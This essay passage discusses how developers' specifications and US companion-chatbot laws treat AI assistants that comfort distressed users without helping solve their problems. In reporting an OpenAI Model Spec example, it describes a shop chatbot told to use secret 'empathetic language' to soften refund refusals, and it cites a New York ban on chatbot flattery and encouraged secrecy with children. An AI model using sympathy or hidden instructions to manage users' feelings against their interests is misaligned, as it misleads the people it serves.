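Developers usually test their own assistants by grading the replies. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes an update, prepared with more than 170 mental-health experts, that was meant to help ChatGPT recognise distress and guide people towards real-world support. After the update, replies that fell short of OpenAI's standards were 65% to 80% less common. That is a large improvement in ChatGPT's replies, but it doesn't show whether more people got help.

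Designers can also slow people down. Garland, Bak-Coleman and colleagues (2026) recommend this for social media in *The case against efficiency*, where they think speed reduces reflection, and they propose several experiments to test it. A delay suits someone writing a furious email at midnight, but it is less useful to a worker who has already put off a complaint for a year.

None of these studies measured how many people solved a fixable problem after an assistant comforted them, offered a next step and followed up. For now, the case for combining all three rests mostly on argument.

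### What developers tell their models to do

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, comes close to the fourth question above. It accepts reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection". Anthropic wants Claude to give weight to users' long-term flourishing without being paternalistic, and not to encourage engagement or reliance that isn't in their interest. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude may provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support.

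Anthropic also tells Claude to consider the deeper aim behind a request. A programmer who asks for help with one bug probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices. By the same reasoning, when the worker asks for sympathy, Claude should mention the complaint they haven't written, though Anthropic doesn't draw that conclusion in this passage. Its example of attention to well-being is a user who must fix some code or lose their job. Claude might notice the user's stress and consider whether to address it.

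In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, its published rules for its assistant, OpenAI (2025) barred the assistant from any relationship that undermines a user's "capacity or desire for meaningful human interactions". The word "desire" makes this rule especially relevant here, since it covers a user who could still make friends but has stopped wanting to. For mental-health conversations, however, OpenAI told the assistant to help users feel heard "rather than focusing on 'fixing' the problem", and to offer resources or referrals. That is sensible for someone in crisis, whom a chatbot can't cure, but less so when the distress has an external cause, such as unpaid wages.

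In two of OpenAI's examples in that version, the assistant offers comfort without solving the problem. In one, a user feels lonely tonight, and the recommended reply is sympathetic, offers to talk and asks what would help most, but doesn't suggest contacting anyone. In the other, which is about confidential instructions, a shop tells its chatbot that it can't give refunds, that it should use "empathetic language" with customers who ask for one, and that it should keep the instruction about language secret. The chatbot may tell customers that staff in the store can approve refunds, so they can still pursue one, but the sympathy is meant to make a refusal easier to take.

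In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a revised version organised around five values. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage that criticises models for optimising for "immediate approval". According to the passage, the model should consider what a user might think after reflection. The user might regret an angry email, or see that a choice that seems harder now "better serves their deeper commitments". The model can raise such points, but it mustn't treat its guess about what the user would eventually decide as the user's actual decision.

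This covers the worker's midnight insult and her unwritten complaint, and it respects her right to do neither. How much it changes behaviour will depend on harder cases. Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do when the values conflict.

Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* suggests that when a decision is unusually consequential, the AI could ask whether the person should be making it quickly, alone or with so little information. But Forethought adds that the AI's main job is to help with the question the person brought. The worker's trouble is that she isn't making a decision on most evenings, so these suggestions wouldn't apply then.

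### What companion-chatbot laws require

By September 2026, twelve US states had passed laws on companion chatbots, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All twelve require providers to disclose that the user is talking to an AI, and to have a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring the user to help. Ten add protections for minors, which generally include measures against manipulative engagement and emotional dependency. Several bar chatbots from posing as mental-health professionals.

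California and New York have since gone further for minors. California's Adam's Law, named after a teenager who died by suicide in 2025, will impose time limits, require built-in mental-health resources and make companies alert parents to threats of self-harm, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026). Eichen and Leong (2026) note in *Adam's Law* that companies must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors, so some adults may get those protections too.

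A New York law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 prohibits a dozen "unsafe" features in chatbots that talk to children. ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) reports that these include flattery, encouraging secrecy and suggesting that the chatbot has feelings or a real relationship with the child. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit, says several categories are vague, making it hard to tell where ordinary responsiveness ends and banned behaviour begins. A provider might respond by making its chatbot colder to all children, including those who need comfort.

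Most of these requirements address how much people use a chatbot or whether they are in danger, as do the break reminders OpenAI added to long ChatGPT sessions. A worker who closes the app after a reminder still has the same problem with their manager. Rules against discouraging children from seeking adult help protect one way for children to get a problem solved, but they don't require the chatbot to find out whether the child has asked an adult for help.

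Colorado, Georgia and Oregon have the closest thing to a rule about unsolved problems. Their laws require providers to escalate their response when a user shows repeated or severe signs of crisis. Under Oregon's law, a single referral isn't enough if the user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after the chatbot has offered crisis resources. Extending this requirement to unpaid wages or a cruel manager would force companies to keep records of adults' private troubles and judge which ones people ought to fix. Advisers often get that judgement wrong, so letting an assistant ask about a fix, and letting the user say no, seems better than legally requiring the assistant to press for one.
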